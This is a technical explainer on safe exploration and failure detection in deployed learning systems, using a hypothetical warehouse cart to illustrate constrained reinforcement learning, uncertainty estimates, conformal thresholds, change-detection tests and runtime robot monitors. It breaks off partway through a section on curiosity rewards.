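# Safe self-correction and exploration in deployed learning systems that detect their own failures

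## What a deployed system must decide when it finds it was wrong

Safe self-correction is the problem of letting a machine-learning system change its own behaviour after a mistake without doing new harm, either through the change or through the search for information behind it. The problem arises once a trained system is deployed and its actions affect people, property or live software. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language-model agent with write access to a company's code. When the situations such a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on, which researchers call distribution shift, its predictions start to fail, and either the system or the people around it must decide what to do next.

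Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score. A related line of research, safe exploration, is about keeping the system within a safety limit at every step while it gathers new experience, as well as in the behaviour it finally learns.

### A cart on a new floor

A hypothetical warehouse delivery cart learned how early to brake by training on rough concrete. The warehouse's owners then seal the floor, and the smoother surface halves the grip of the cart's wheels. When the cart next brakes for a worker, at 2 metres per second, its model predicts a stop within 34 centimetres, but it needs 68. These distances follow from the textbook formula for sliding friction, with coefficients of 0.6 for the rough concrete and 0.3 for the sealed floor. The 34-centimetre difference is a prediction error,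 the gap between what a system expected to observe and what it observed.

The cart should then run a loop that starts with detecting the error. Unless it compares its predicted stops with its actual ones, it won't detect anything until it hits something. Next it has to find the cause, because a sealed floor, worn brake pads, a heavier load and a dirty wheel sensor all produce late stops but call for different responses. Worn pads need a mechanic, and a cart that just learned to brake earlier would hide a fault that keeps getting worse.

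If the floor is the cause, the cart must choose what to learn. It should learn how well it grips the sealed surface at different speeds and loads, but not try to learn the few centimetres of scatter between identical stops, which no amount of data will remove. It then gathers data within limits, perhaps by making slow test stops in an empty aisle, and updates its braking rule. Somebody has to test the new rule, including on rough concrete, which still covers half the building and where the old rule worked well. The new rule is then released on this cart, and possibly on two hundred others, with a copy of the old rule kept in reserve. The process then repeats, because the new rule changes which situations the cart meets.

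At any of these stages, the cart can also slow to a crawl, stop, or call a person instead of learning. Those options mean fewer deliveries, so the decision is always a tradeoff between doing the job and avoiding harm. The field has a standard way to formalize this tradeoff.

### Reward, cost and a budget

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the cart's speed, its load, and its distance from the nearest person. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as braking at half force. A policy, written π, is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. Each step produces two numbers, a reward that measures how well the job is going and a safety cost that measures how dangerous the step was. The safety cost is never negative.

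Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the decision problem in its usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, *r* is the reward, *c* is the safety cost, and *d* is the budget. 𝔼 is the average over all possible random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within *d*. This is called a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

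Reward and danger are kept as separate numbers because, if danger were subtracted from reward, enough parcels delivered on time would outweigh a collision. Wendl and colleagues argue that the separation stops a system from achieving high performance through harmful behaviour, but this holds only for harm that the cost function registers. If a cart's cost function counts collisions with people but not with shelving, it does not discourage the cart from hitting shelving.

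If a system learns on the job, the budget must hold for the policy in use during every round of learning, and this condition is what makes the subject hard. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish safe exploration from the rest of safe reinforcement learning by the requirement that all intermediate policies be safe too. Poor performance during learning is tolerable. The cart may deliver late while it relearns its brakes, but it may not run anyone over, even if that would make it a better driver later.

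### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

The budget in the formula limits only the average cost, so a system can stay within it and still commit a serious violation. Suppose the cart must keep half a metre away from people, the safety cost is the number of centimetres by which it intrudes on that space, and the budget is 10 centimetres per shift. If the cart keeps its distance for nine shifts and rolls right up to a worker on the tenth, it has intruded by 50 centimetres in ten shifts, which averages 5 per shift and is within budget.

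Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, objects that a driving policy can meet its budget for expected cost and still produce short bursts of unsafe manoeuvres. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a similar problem for chemical processes with a maximum temperature, where the constraint limits the expected cost over many runs but does not prohibit overheating in any particular run.

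The alternative is a threshold τ at each step, so that *c* ≤ τ every time the system acts. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, measure violations by adding up only the excesses above the threshold, so very safe steps cannot offset dangerous ones. They also define an action as safe only if its own cost is under the threshold and every state it could lead to also offers a safe action. The second condition matters for anything with momentum. A cart at full speed half a metre from a worker on a sealed floor has not hit anyone yet, but it has no safe action left. However, the threshold applies to an action's average cost, and their algorithm may still break it while learning. They prove that the total excess grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of learning episodes.

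The simplest way to convert a total budget into step limits, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out as a lemma, is to track the cost a run has incurred and require each step to cost no more than what remains. This keeps every run within budget, not just the average run, but it also lets the system use the whole budget at once. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the first step may cost 10. Tomashevskiy divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, which would allow 0.1 at the first step, and tightens the limit further in dense or changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, this check cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, compared with the same learned policy without the check. The guarantee behind it assumes that an action within the limit always exists. Unused budget also carries over, so if the first 99 steps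 cost nothing, the last step may cost the full 10 unless the traffic term lowers the limit.

Setting the budget to zero removes the difference between the two kinds of limit. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected total of zero means zero cost at every step, apart from events of probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) can use a zero budget because it restricts its claim to the finished policy. Its training happens in simulation or another controlled setting where violations do no damage. The cart's makers presumably included rough concrete in their simulator, but the cart is now working among people, where violations can do damage.

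### When there is no second attempt

Theorists have proved that ordinary trial and error can work well. They judge a learner by its regret, the reward it lost compared with some reference policy, usually the best one. A learner counts as successful if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. Most algorithms with such guarantees in effect try every behaviour and keep what works. A bad early choice does not matter by this measure, because its loss is averaged over thousands of good steps.

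Later good behaviour cannot make up for an irreversible error. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards. They also note that some definitions of regret hide this problem by comparing the learner with the reference policy only in states the learner itself reaches. By this measure, a learner that has wrecked everything scores perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally useless and the reference policy could do no better.

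Small risks also pile up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened so far, and multiply these chances together to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. The steps need not be independent of each other, because each factor is already conditional on survival up to that point. Let every step be 99.99% safe and let there be 10,000 of them:

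$$0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37$$

A cart that brakes 500 times a day makes 10,000 stops in 20 days. If each stop carries an independent one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63%. To have a 99% chance of avoiding one, the cart would need a risk of about one in a million per stop, a hundred times lower.

Steady improvement also fails to protect the cart unless it is fast enough. If the risk at stop number *t* is 1/*t* from the second stop onwards, the risk at the ten-thousandth stop is one in 10,000, and the average over all the stops is below a tenth of a percent. But the chance of getting through all those stops unharmed is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to exactly one in 10,000. If the risk falls as 1/*t*² instead, the chance is about one half. When a single failure ends things, the goal should therefore be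 to keep the sum of the risks over all stops small, rather than the standard goal of an average that goes to zero.

Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing it can observe tells them apart. If the learner avoids an untried action, it may miss Heaven, but if it tries the action, it may end up in Hell. Suppose a learning rule picks the first action with probability *p*. It succeeds with probability *p* if the first action is the good one, and with probability 1 − *p* if the second is. One of those numbers is at most a half, so no rule can guarantee more than a 50% chance of success in both cases.

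The problem is a worst case that deliberately makes few assumptions. It shows that every guarantee of safe learning needs an added assumption or resource, and Plaut and colleagues sort the literature by what is added. The most common assumption is that errors are recoverable, often because somebody resets the system after each attempt. A smaller group of papers gives the learner prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy already known to be safe. The third approach is outside help, and Plaut and colleagues' own theorems assume a mentor whom the learner can ask. Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from control theory, that a learner with no model of its surroundings can discover dangerous transitions only by making them.

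The cart can learn something about stopping at full speed by stopping at walking pace on the sealed floor, which carries little risk. The slow stop is informative because grip does not usually change abruptly between the two speeds. But that is an assumption about floors, and it needs to be justified.

### A controller for the loop

At present, people mostly run the loop. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) want to move that job inside the machine. Their paper, which came out of Meta in March, divides learning into two systems and adds a third to direct them.

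System A learns by observing. It builds a predictive model from whatever data arrives, which works well at scale, but it cannot decide which data it needs next, and observation alone separates cause from correlation poorly. System B learns by acting towards a goal. It can discover what an action causes, but only with a very large number of attempts. System A's predictions can let System B plan instead of relying on trial and error, and System B can collect the data from which System A learns most.

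System M, for meta-control, does the switching by opening or closing the paths along which data flows between A, B and a memory of past episodes. It uses a few summary signals, including prediction error and uncertainty, and does not handle images or motor commands. In the warehouse, a run of late stops would raise the prediction error. M might then switch B from deliveries to test stops, send the results to A for learning, and return B to deliveries once the error had fallen.

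Dupoux and colleagues want M's core rules, a table of when to explore, plan and act, to stay fixed for the system's whole working life while A and B go on learning. This is partly because A needs B's data, B needs A's representations, and M needs trustworthy error signals from both, so if all three began from nothing, none could start learning. Animals avoid this problem because they inherit much of their nervous system, and many of the signals that direct their learning are simple to compute. The proposal copies this with an outer process, modelled on evolution, that would run very many simulated lifetimes and select the M, and the starting points for A and B, that do best on a score written by people. M is therefore learned in a sense, but never by the individual that uses it. An obvious counter-example is a child who learns at school how to study. Dupoux and colleagues concede that a fixed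 M "may seem a bit extreme", but reply that fixed rules for paying attention to teachers, or for replaying memories, can support quite advanced ways of learning.

A fixed M has a safety advantage, although the paper does not base its case for one on safety. Engineers can inspect a controller once and keep relying on it if it cannot rewrite itself, and the paper does suggest auditing M and keeping the power to constrain it. The weak spot is System B's objective, which is expected reward with no cost budget. Pain signals and built-in detectors for things like heights come closest to such a budget, but the paper warns that systems driven by internal signals may come to pursue those signals for their own sake.

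The design also has no working implementation. Each simulated life gives the outer process only one data point, so the search would need millions of lives. The paper describes fully autonomous learning of broad scope as "probably decades away", but gives no calculation for that estimate. Relearning one braking distance is a much smaller problem than the broad learning the estimate covers. It is close to what engineers call adaptive control, in which a controller re-estimates a few physical quantities as it runs.

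Their claim that deployed models today learn "essentially nothing" is already too strong for some products. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes a code-suggestion model that its makers retrain on users' acceptances and rejections every 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports new versions of a coding agent as often as every five hours. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells automatic retraining on live feedback to other firms. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method from Google's researchers, so far used only in research, that moves what a model learns in use into its permanent weights during a scheduled offline phase.

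These cases shorten the delay between a mistake and its correction from months to hours. They do less to address the underlying complaint that learning remains in the hands of human experts. At Cursor, engineers still decide which user reactions count as reward and which tests a new version must pass. These systems also operate where mistakes do little harm, since a bad code suggestion usually causes the user only a moment's irritation and the next one can be better.

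## How a system detects that its predictions have failed

The simplest detector subtracts the predicted outcome from the measured one to get the prediction error, such as the cart's 34-centimetre error on the sealed floor. This error is known only after the cart has stopped, too late to prevent that stop. Some predictions also can't be checked against a measurement. If the cart brakes because its model predicts that a worker will step into its path, and she waits because it braked, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. A single large error is also not enough to tell whether the floor has changed or the cart has only crossed a puddle. Other detectors fill some of these gaps but have other weaknesses.

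### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task separately, for instance from different random starting points. Each member predicts the outcome of a situation and estimates how widely the actual outcome will vary around that prediction. The members tend to agree where the training data determine the answer, but their predictions differ where the data are sparse. The system can detect this disagreement before it acts.

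Suppose there are *N* members, and member *i* predicts a mean μᵢ with noise variance σᵢ². If every member counts equally, the total variance of the ensemble's prediction splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2\;+\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

Here μ̄ is the average of the members' means. The average of the noise variances measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that no amount of data removes. The variance of the means measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

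If the cart approaches a stop at just over 3 metres per second, faster than before, its five models might predict braking distances of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.01 square metres. The variance of the five predictions is 0.32, so the total variance is 0.33. More data could remove the 0.32 that comes from disagreement between the models, so a few slow test stops would be worth making. If all five models instead predict 1.8 metres with a noise variance of 0.33, the total is the same but more data cannot reduce it. Test stops would not help, and the cart should leave more room. Designers also use disagreement between models as a curiosity reward, which steers a system towards data it has yet to learn from.

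The split doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. If all five learned on rough concrete and none receives information about the surface, they will all predict a stop of about 0.9 metres, half the true distance, with little uncertainty of either sort. Ensembles can also raise false alarms. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) compared several detectors on robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations. The ensemble members often disagreed when the gripper was about to grasp or release something, because the demonstrations varied at those moments, and the ensembles flagged many states where nothing was wrong.

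### Distance from familiar data

Another way to get a warning before acting is to measure how far the current input lies from the training data. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this for vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They read the model's features, the numbers in the layer just before its output, and compute a Mahalanobis distance:

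$$D^2=(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

Here *f* is the current feature vector, μ is its average over the training data, and Σ describes how much the features varied and how they varied together. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training data varied little. For the cart, an extra 5 kilograms counts for little if past loads spanned a range of 100 kilograms, but a slight change in how the floor reflects light could count for a lot.

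This detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is different from whether a prediction has failed. If the sealant is clear, the floor looks the same on camera and the detector's distance barely changes, although the cart now needs twice the room to stop. A new poster on the wall raises the detector's distance but doesn't affect braking.

Seligmann and colleagues therefore add a check on the robot's plans. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. When the robot is in trouble, the overlapping part often keeps changing from one plan to the next. They tested plan consistency and distance on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy, and scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With one of their two robot models, plan consistency did better on a precise block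 task (0.92 against 0.83 for distance), while distance did better on a long drawer task (0.90 against 0.83). An alarm triggered by either signal worked on both tasks, scoring 0.91 on the drawer task and 0.86 on the block task, where it was less accurate than plan consistency alone.

A robot can fail even when its successive plans are consistent. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a robot can stall or drift off course when its policy produces constant outputs. Each new plan then repeats the last one, so a consistency check would not detect the failure.

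### Tests for change over time

One late stop may be bad luck, but a run of them is evidence that something has changed. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a detector that accumulates this evidence by ranking and betting. For the cart, each new stop's p-value would be the share of all stops so far, including the new one, that overshot by at least as much as the new one did. If nothing has changed, a new stop is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

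The test then bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. Suppose it starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever the p-value falls in the lower half, and halves it otherwise. While nothing changes, this is a fair game, so the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, no matter how long the cart is in service.

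If the owners seal the floor just as the betting begins, every stop overshoots more than the old ones, and the stake passes 100 at the twelfth stop. If the test first runs through 100 ordinary stops, half of them wins and half losses, the stake shrinks to less than a millionth of its starting value, and the alarm then takes 47 stops on the sealed floor. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) treats the second case as the usual one, since a deployed model tends to run normally for a long and unknown period before anything breaks. The paper also describes test-time contamination, in which observations made after the change join the pool that later ones are ranked against. Once sealed-floor stops outnumber the old ones in the pool, many new sealed-floor stops rank as ordinary, and a test that has not raised the alarm by then may never do so.

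This kind of alarm does not identify the cause. *WATCH* (2025) uses related tests to help distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how outputs depend on them. For the cart, these tests would help distinguish heavier parcels from a slicker floor, but not a slicker floor from worn brake pads, because the latter two both change how far the cart travels at a given speed and load.

### Setting a threshold from past errors

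Conformal prediction is a way to decide how large an error is too large. The cart's engineers take its errors on 99 stops that its model did not train on, sort them by size, and pick the 90th smallest, which might be 6 centimetres. If the next stop happens under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than 6 centimetres. The cart can then give each prediction as a range of plus or minus 6 centimetres and count any result outside that range as a miss. The method works with any model and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

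It needs the old and new stops to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The sealed floor breaks this condition. If all stops are now 34 centimetres longer than predicted, all of them fall outside the predicted range, instead of one in ten.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the condition by letting the method correct itself after each outcome. Their version adjusts the target error rate. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a form that moves the threshold *q* directly:

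$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha)$$

The term *e* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and η is the step size. With α at 0.1 and η at 5 centimetres, a miss raises the threshold by 4.5 centimetres and a hit lowers it by 0.5. The threshold starts at 6 centimetres, and the cart misses seven times in a row on the sealed floor, which raises the threshold to 37.5. The threshold then falls with each hit until it is below 34, when another miss raises it again, so about one stop in ten is a miss.

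After those first seven misses, the alarm rate returns to normal, but the braking model is as wrong as before because the adaptive update widens the stated range without changing the prediction. This protects people only if the cart's braking rule uses the wider range to leave extra room. An engineer who wants to know about the floor should watch the threshold, which has risen sixfold.

The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of events. If errors never exceed one metre, then by Gui and colleagues' bound the number of misses never differs from a tenth of the stops by more than (100 + 5)/5, or 21. After 2,100 stops, about four days' work for the cart, the miss rate must be within one percentage point of its 10% target. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the volatility of twelve stocks and found that it performed well on all of them, while a fixed threshold clearly failed on four.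 For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to their 90% target.

This is also a limit on an average, so it has the same weakness as the average cost budget. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that long-run guarantees do not imply valid coverage at individual time points. A method that gave an infinitely wide range on nine stops and an empty one on the tenth would meet its target exactly.

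Gui and colleagues show that forcing the average miss rate to stay close to its target can make individual steps worse. Over 10,000 stops under unchanging conditions, a perfect threshold would produce about 1,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 30 by chance. A method whose count may never deviate from the expected number by more than 21 must keep moving away from the right threshold to stay within that limit. They prove that a method can achieve the best possible rate of accuracy under stable conditions only if the permitted deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that the best step size depends on how much conditions will shift, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès avoid having to choose one by running several step sizes in parallel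 and combining the results.

### Errors that matter to the task

All the detectors described so far treat errors of the same size the same way, whatever their consequences. Suppose the cart predicts that a worker will stand still, and she takes one step. The error is harmless if she steps away from the cart, but an error of the same size could injure her if she steps towards it. A detector that raises an alarm in both cases will often stop the cart unnecessarily.

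*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that separates harmful prediction errors from harmless ones by looking at cost instead of distance from the prediction. A self-driving car's planner samples many possible futures for each nearby vehicle and computes a cost for each future, based on factors such as the time to a collision. Once the other vehicle has moved, the detector computes the cost of what actually happened and ranks it among the predicted costs. It raises an alarm only if the actual cost is higher than nearly all of them. If a neighbouring car unexpectedly turns away, the cost drops and the detector raises no alarm.

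The ranking guarantees a limit on false alarms without requiring any data. Suppose the planner samples 59 futures and the alarm goes off only when the real cost exceeds the cost of all of them. A false alarm here means that the alarm goes off when the real cost is not in the worst 5% of the predicted distribution. This can happen only if none of the 59 samples fell in that worst 5%, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The same analysis cannot also give a strong bound on missed failures, because the two bounds add up to one.

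Farid and colleagues tested the cost-based detector on 260 simulated driving scenarios, which contained 2,568 prediction periods. Labelling by eye, without looking at the costs, they judged that 3.5% of the periods contained a harmful error. The area under the detector's ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.946. A detector that went off whenever another car did something to which the predictor had assigned a low probability scored 0.693. At its best setting, the cost-based detector missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and raised false alarms in 8.4% of the harmless periods. Because harmful errors were rare, this meant roughly 200 false alarms for 80 correct ones.

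The theoretical guarantee also depended on how failure was defined. When the team set the detector to miss no more than 5% of failures, it missed 13.9%, because the human labels did not match the rule that only the worst 5% of costs count as failures. The best setting corresponded to counting about the worst 35% as failures. As with the safety cost in the decision problem, a detector built on the planner's cost can detect a harm only if the harm raises that cost.

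*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) uses recorded drives to measure a planner's regret. Regret is the difference between the probabilities the planner would have given to its best action and to the action it took, had it known how others would behave. Using probabilities puts different situations on the same scale. In one simulated scene, the car pulled out to change lanes because it wrongly expected a stopped truck to move, and it crashed. In another, it swerved hard to avoid traffic at an intersection. The two decisions score about equally badly when regret is measured in raw reward (11.4 and 11.7), but the crash scores clearly worse when it is measured in probabilities (0.56 against 0.34). Retraining the predictor on only the 23% of deployment data with high regret worked about as well as retraining on all of it.

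A cruder method is to track only overall performance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a test that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure of risk has increased significantly, and that controls false alarms even though it checks continuously. The test needs the true outcome for at least some predictions, either immediately or after a delay.

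### Predicting failure on robots

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined several of these ideas to predict whether a robot would fail at its task. They tested this on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. To provoke failures, they varied conditions such as block size and the chair's starting position.

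The FIPER detector uses two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar a view is. A network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar images, and it copies badly on images unlike those it was trained on. The second measures how scattered the action plans are when many are sampled for the same view, but it tolerates a few distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. FIPER adds up each signal over a short window and raises an alarm when both totals exceed their conformal thresholds. These thresholds are calculated from successful runs only, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, so nobody has to stage failures.

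FIPER classified runs with a balanced accuracy of 78%, the average of its accuracy on failed and on successful runs. The best of four earlier methods reached 69%. The results depend heavily on how the detector combines the signals and sets its thresholds:

| Alarm goes off when | Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs left alone | Average alarm time, as a share of the time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
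| both signals are high | varies over the run, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| both signals are high | conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| either signal is high | conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| either signal is high | varies over the run, no guarantee | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

The version with the best overall score interrupts about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. That version lacks the conformal guarantee, which limits only false alarms on familiar, successful runs. No version has a guarantee about missed failures, because that would require data on failures. For both FIPER and its rivals, Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type that scored best across these same tasks, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

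Liu and colleagues built a monitor that learns a model of how each action changes the scene. It uses this model to simulate the robot's policy ten steps ahead in 200 possible futures, then checks whether these futures look unfamiliar or resemble the moments just before earlier human interventions. If so, it calls a human supervisor, who can take over. After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the robot and its supervisor completed 92.5% of attempts at packing coffee pods, compared with 57.5% for a rival system that used an ensemble and a learned estimate of risk. In the first round, a person had to watch the new system constantly to supply the training labels.

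The monitor's predicted failures overlapped by only 21 to 32% with the moments a person would have flagged, though this was higher than for any competing method. Each task had just one human subject, and the robots worked on slow manipulation tasks where mistakes are fairly easy to undo. A cart in a busy aisle has less time to simulate outcomes, and its mistakes can do more harm.

### Language models checking their own work

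A language-model agent can reread its answer to look for mistakes, but doing so can make it less accurate. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the models of the time. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using its review. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

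GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. A debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses in total. But a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%, so the debate's gain seems to come from sampling more answers and not from criticism.

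Those models are long out of date, and later work found more ability than this result suggests. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the middle of models' written reasoning and let the models continue. A range of openly available models often recovered, sometimes acknowledging the error and sometimes working around it without mentioning it. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this, and Silver and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models amplify an existing ability.

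Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of error. A planted error is one the model might never have made, and the surrounding steps may still lead to the right answer. When a model reviews its own error, the gap in knowledge that caused the error can also make it look correct.

Researchers can look for signs of failure in a model's internal features instead of asking the model whether it is right. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small classifier on the internal features of vision-language-action models, using both successful and failed runs, to output a single score for how likely the robot is to fail. The information in these features about success and failure transferred to tasks the classifier had not seen.

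Turning such a score into an alarm requires calibration, which has the same problem as the cart's 99 old stops. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found that SAFE's thresholds became unreliable when clutter, lighting or the wording of instructions changed. They added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. On a real robot arm running one model, this raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. But because more than half the runs in that test failed, flagging every run would have scored 0.73. With a second model, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run. Including such changes in the data helps, but it can only cover the kinds of change that someone anticipated.

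### Confident errors

Suppose the sealant is clear, the cart's five models were all trained on rough concrete, and its wheels lock when it brakes hard. The models agree, the floor looks familiar in the camera images, and successive plans are consistent. Subtracting the predicted stopping distance from the measured one can also fail to reveal the error. A sensor that counts wheel turns records too short a distance when locked wheels slide, so the stop may appear exactly as long as the models predicted. Every conformal threshold and change test that uses those readings then has the same error. A ceiling camera doesn't rely on wheel turns, so measuring a single stop with it would show that the cart had slid twice as far as predicted.

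Huang and colleagues' experiment shows how much one piece of outside information can help. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the mathematics problems right when they used the correct answers to tell it when to stop revising, compared with 89.0% when it decided for itself. The labels only kept the model from changing answers that were already right, without explaining what was wrong with the others.

As Huang and colleagues point out, anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask the model. Deployed systems therefore have to rely on partial checks. A coding agent can run a program's tests, which catch a confident mistake if they cover it, and the warehouse can measure a sample of the cart's stops with a tape. These checks take time and cover only part of what a system does, so they are most useful where a mistake would do the most damage, whether or not the system reports any doubt.

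## How a system chooses what to learn next

Suppose the ceiling camera has shown that the cart slides twice as far as its model predicts. The cart could measure its stopping distance at other speeds, with heavier loads, or in aisles it hasn't entered since the owners sealed the floor. Every test stop takes time away from deliveries and carries some risk, so the cart needs a rule for choosing which measurement to make first.

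In reinforcement learning, designers usually put this rule into the reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the combined reward at step *t* as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

The extrinsic reward, *r*ᵉ, measures how well the system is doing its task. The intrinsic reward, *r*ⁱ, often called a curiosity reward, is given for finding things out, and β sets its weight. Curiosity rewards help most when the extrinsic reward is rare. For example, a robot that earns a reward only at the exit of a maze gets no guidance until it has reached the exit once. The main candidates for the intrinsic reward are prediction error, disagreement within an ensemble, expected information gain and learning progress.

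### Prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the error itself:

$$r_t^{i} = \lVert s_{t+1}-\hat{s}_{t+1}\rVert^{2}$$

Here *ŝ* is the predicted next state and *s* is the actual next state. This reward sends the cart to the places its model predicts worst. As the model improves there, the error shrinks and the cart moves on.

The rule works only if the errors come from things the cart could learn. If a robot exploring a maze finds a television showing static, it can't learn to predict the next frame however long it watches. The error stays high, so the reward does too, and the robot stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. In a warehouse, a flickering lamp could have the same effect on the cart.

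### Disagreement

An alternative is to reward only the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between ensemble members, which the variance split in the previous section separates from noise:

$$r_t^{i} = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[f_k(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here *f*ₖ is the prediction of member *k*. With enough data, all the members predict the same average for the static and the reward disappears, but this can take a lot of data. If each member estimates a coin's chance of heads from its own set of tosses, a typical estimate is off by 25 percentage points after 4 tosses and still off by 2.5 after 400. Until the estimates converge, the rule rewards studying the coin.

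If the cart's models all make the same error about the sealed floor, they don't disagree, so the rule gives the cart no reason to test the floor. A reward for prediction error would send the cart there after a single surprising stop.

### Expected information gain

Information theory offers a more exact rule. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let *y* be the result of a test and *h* a hypothesis about the world. The expected information gain is

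$$\text{IG}=H\big[p(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[H\big[p(y\mid h)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the result before the test. The second is the average uncertainty about the result that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that would remain even with that knowledge. The difference also equals the average amount by which the test reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis.

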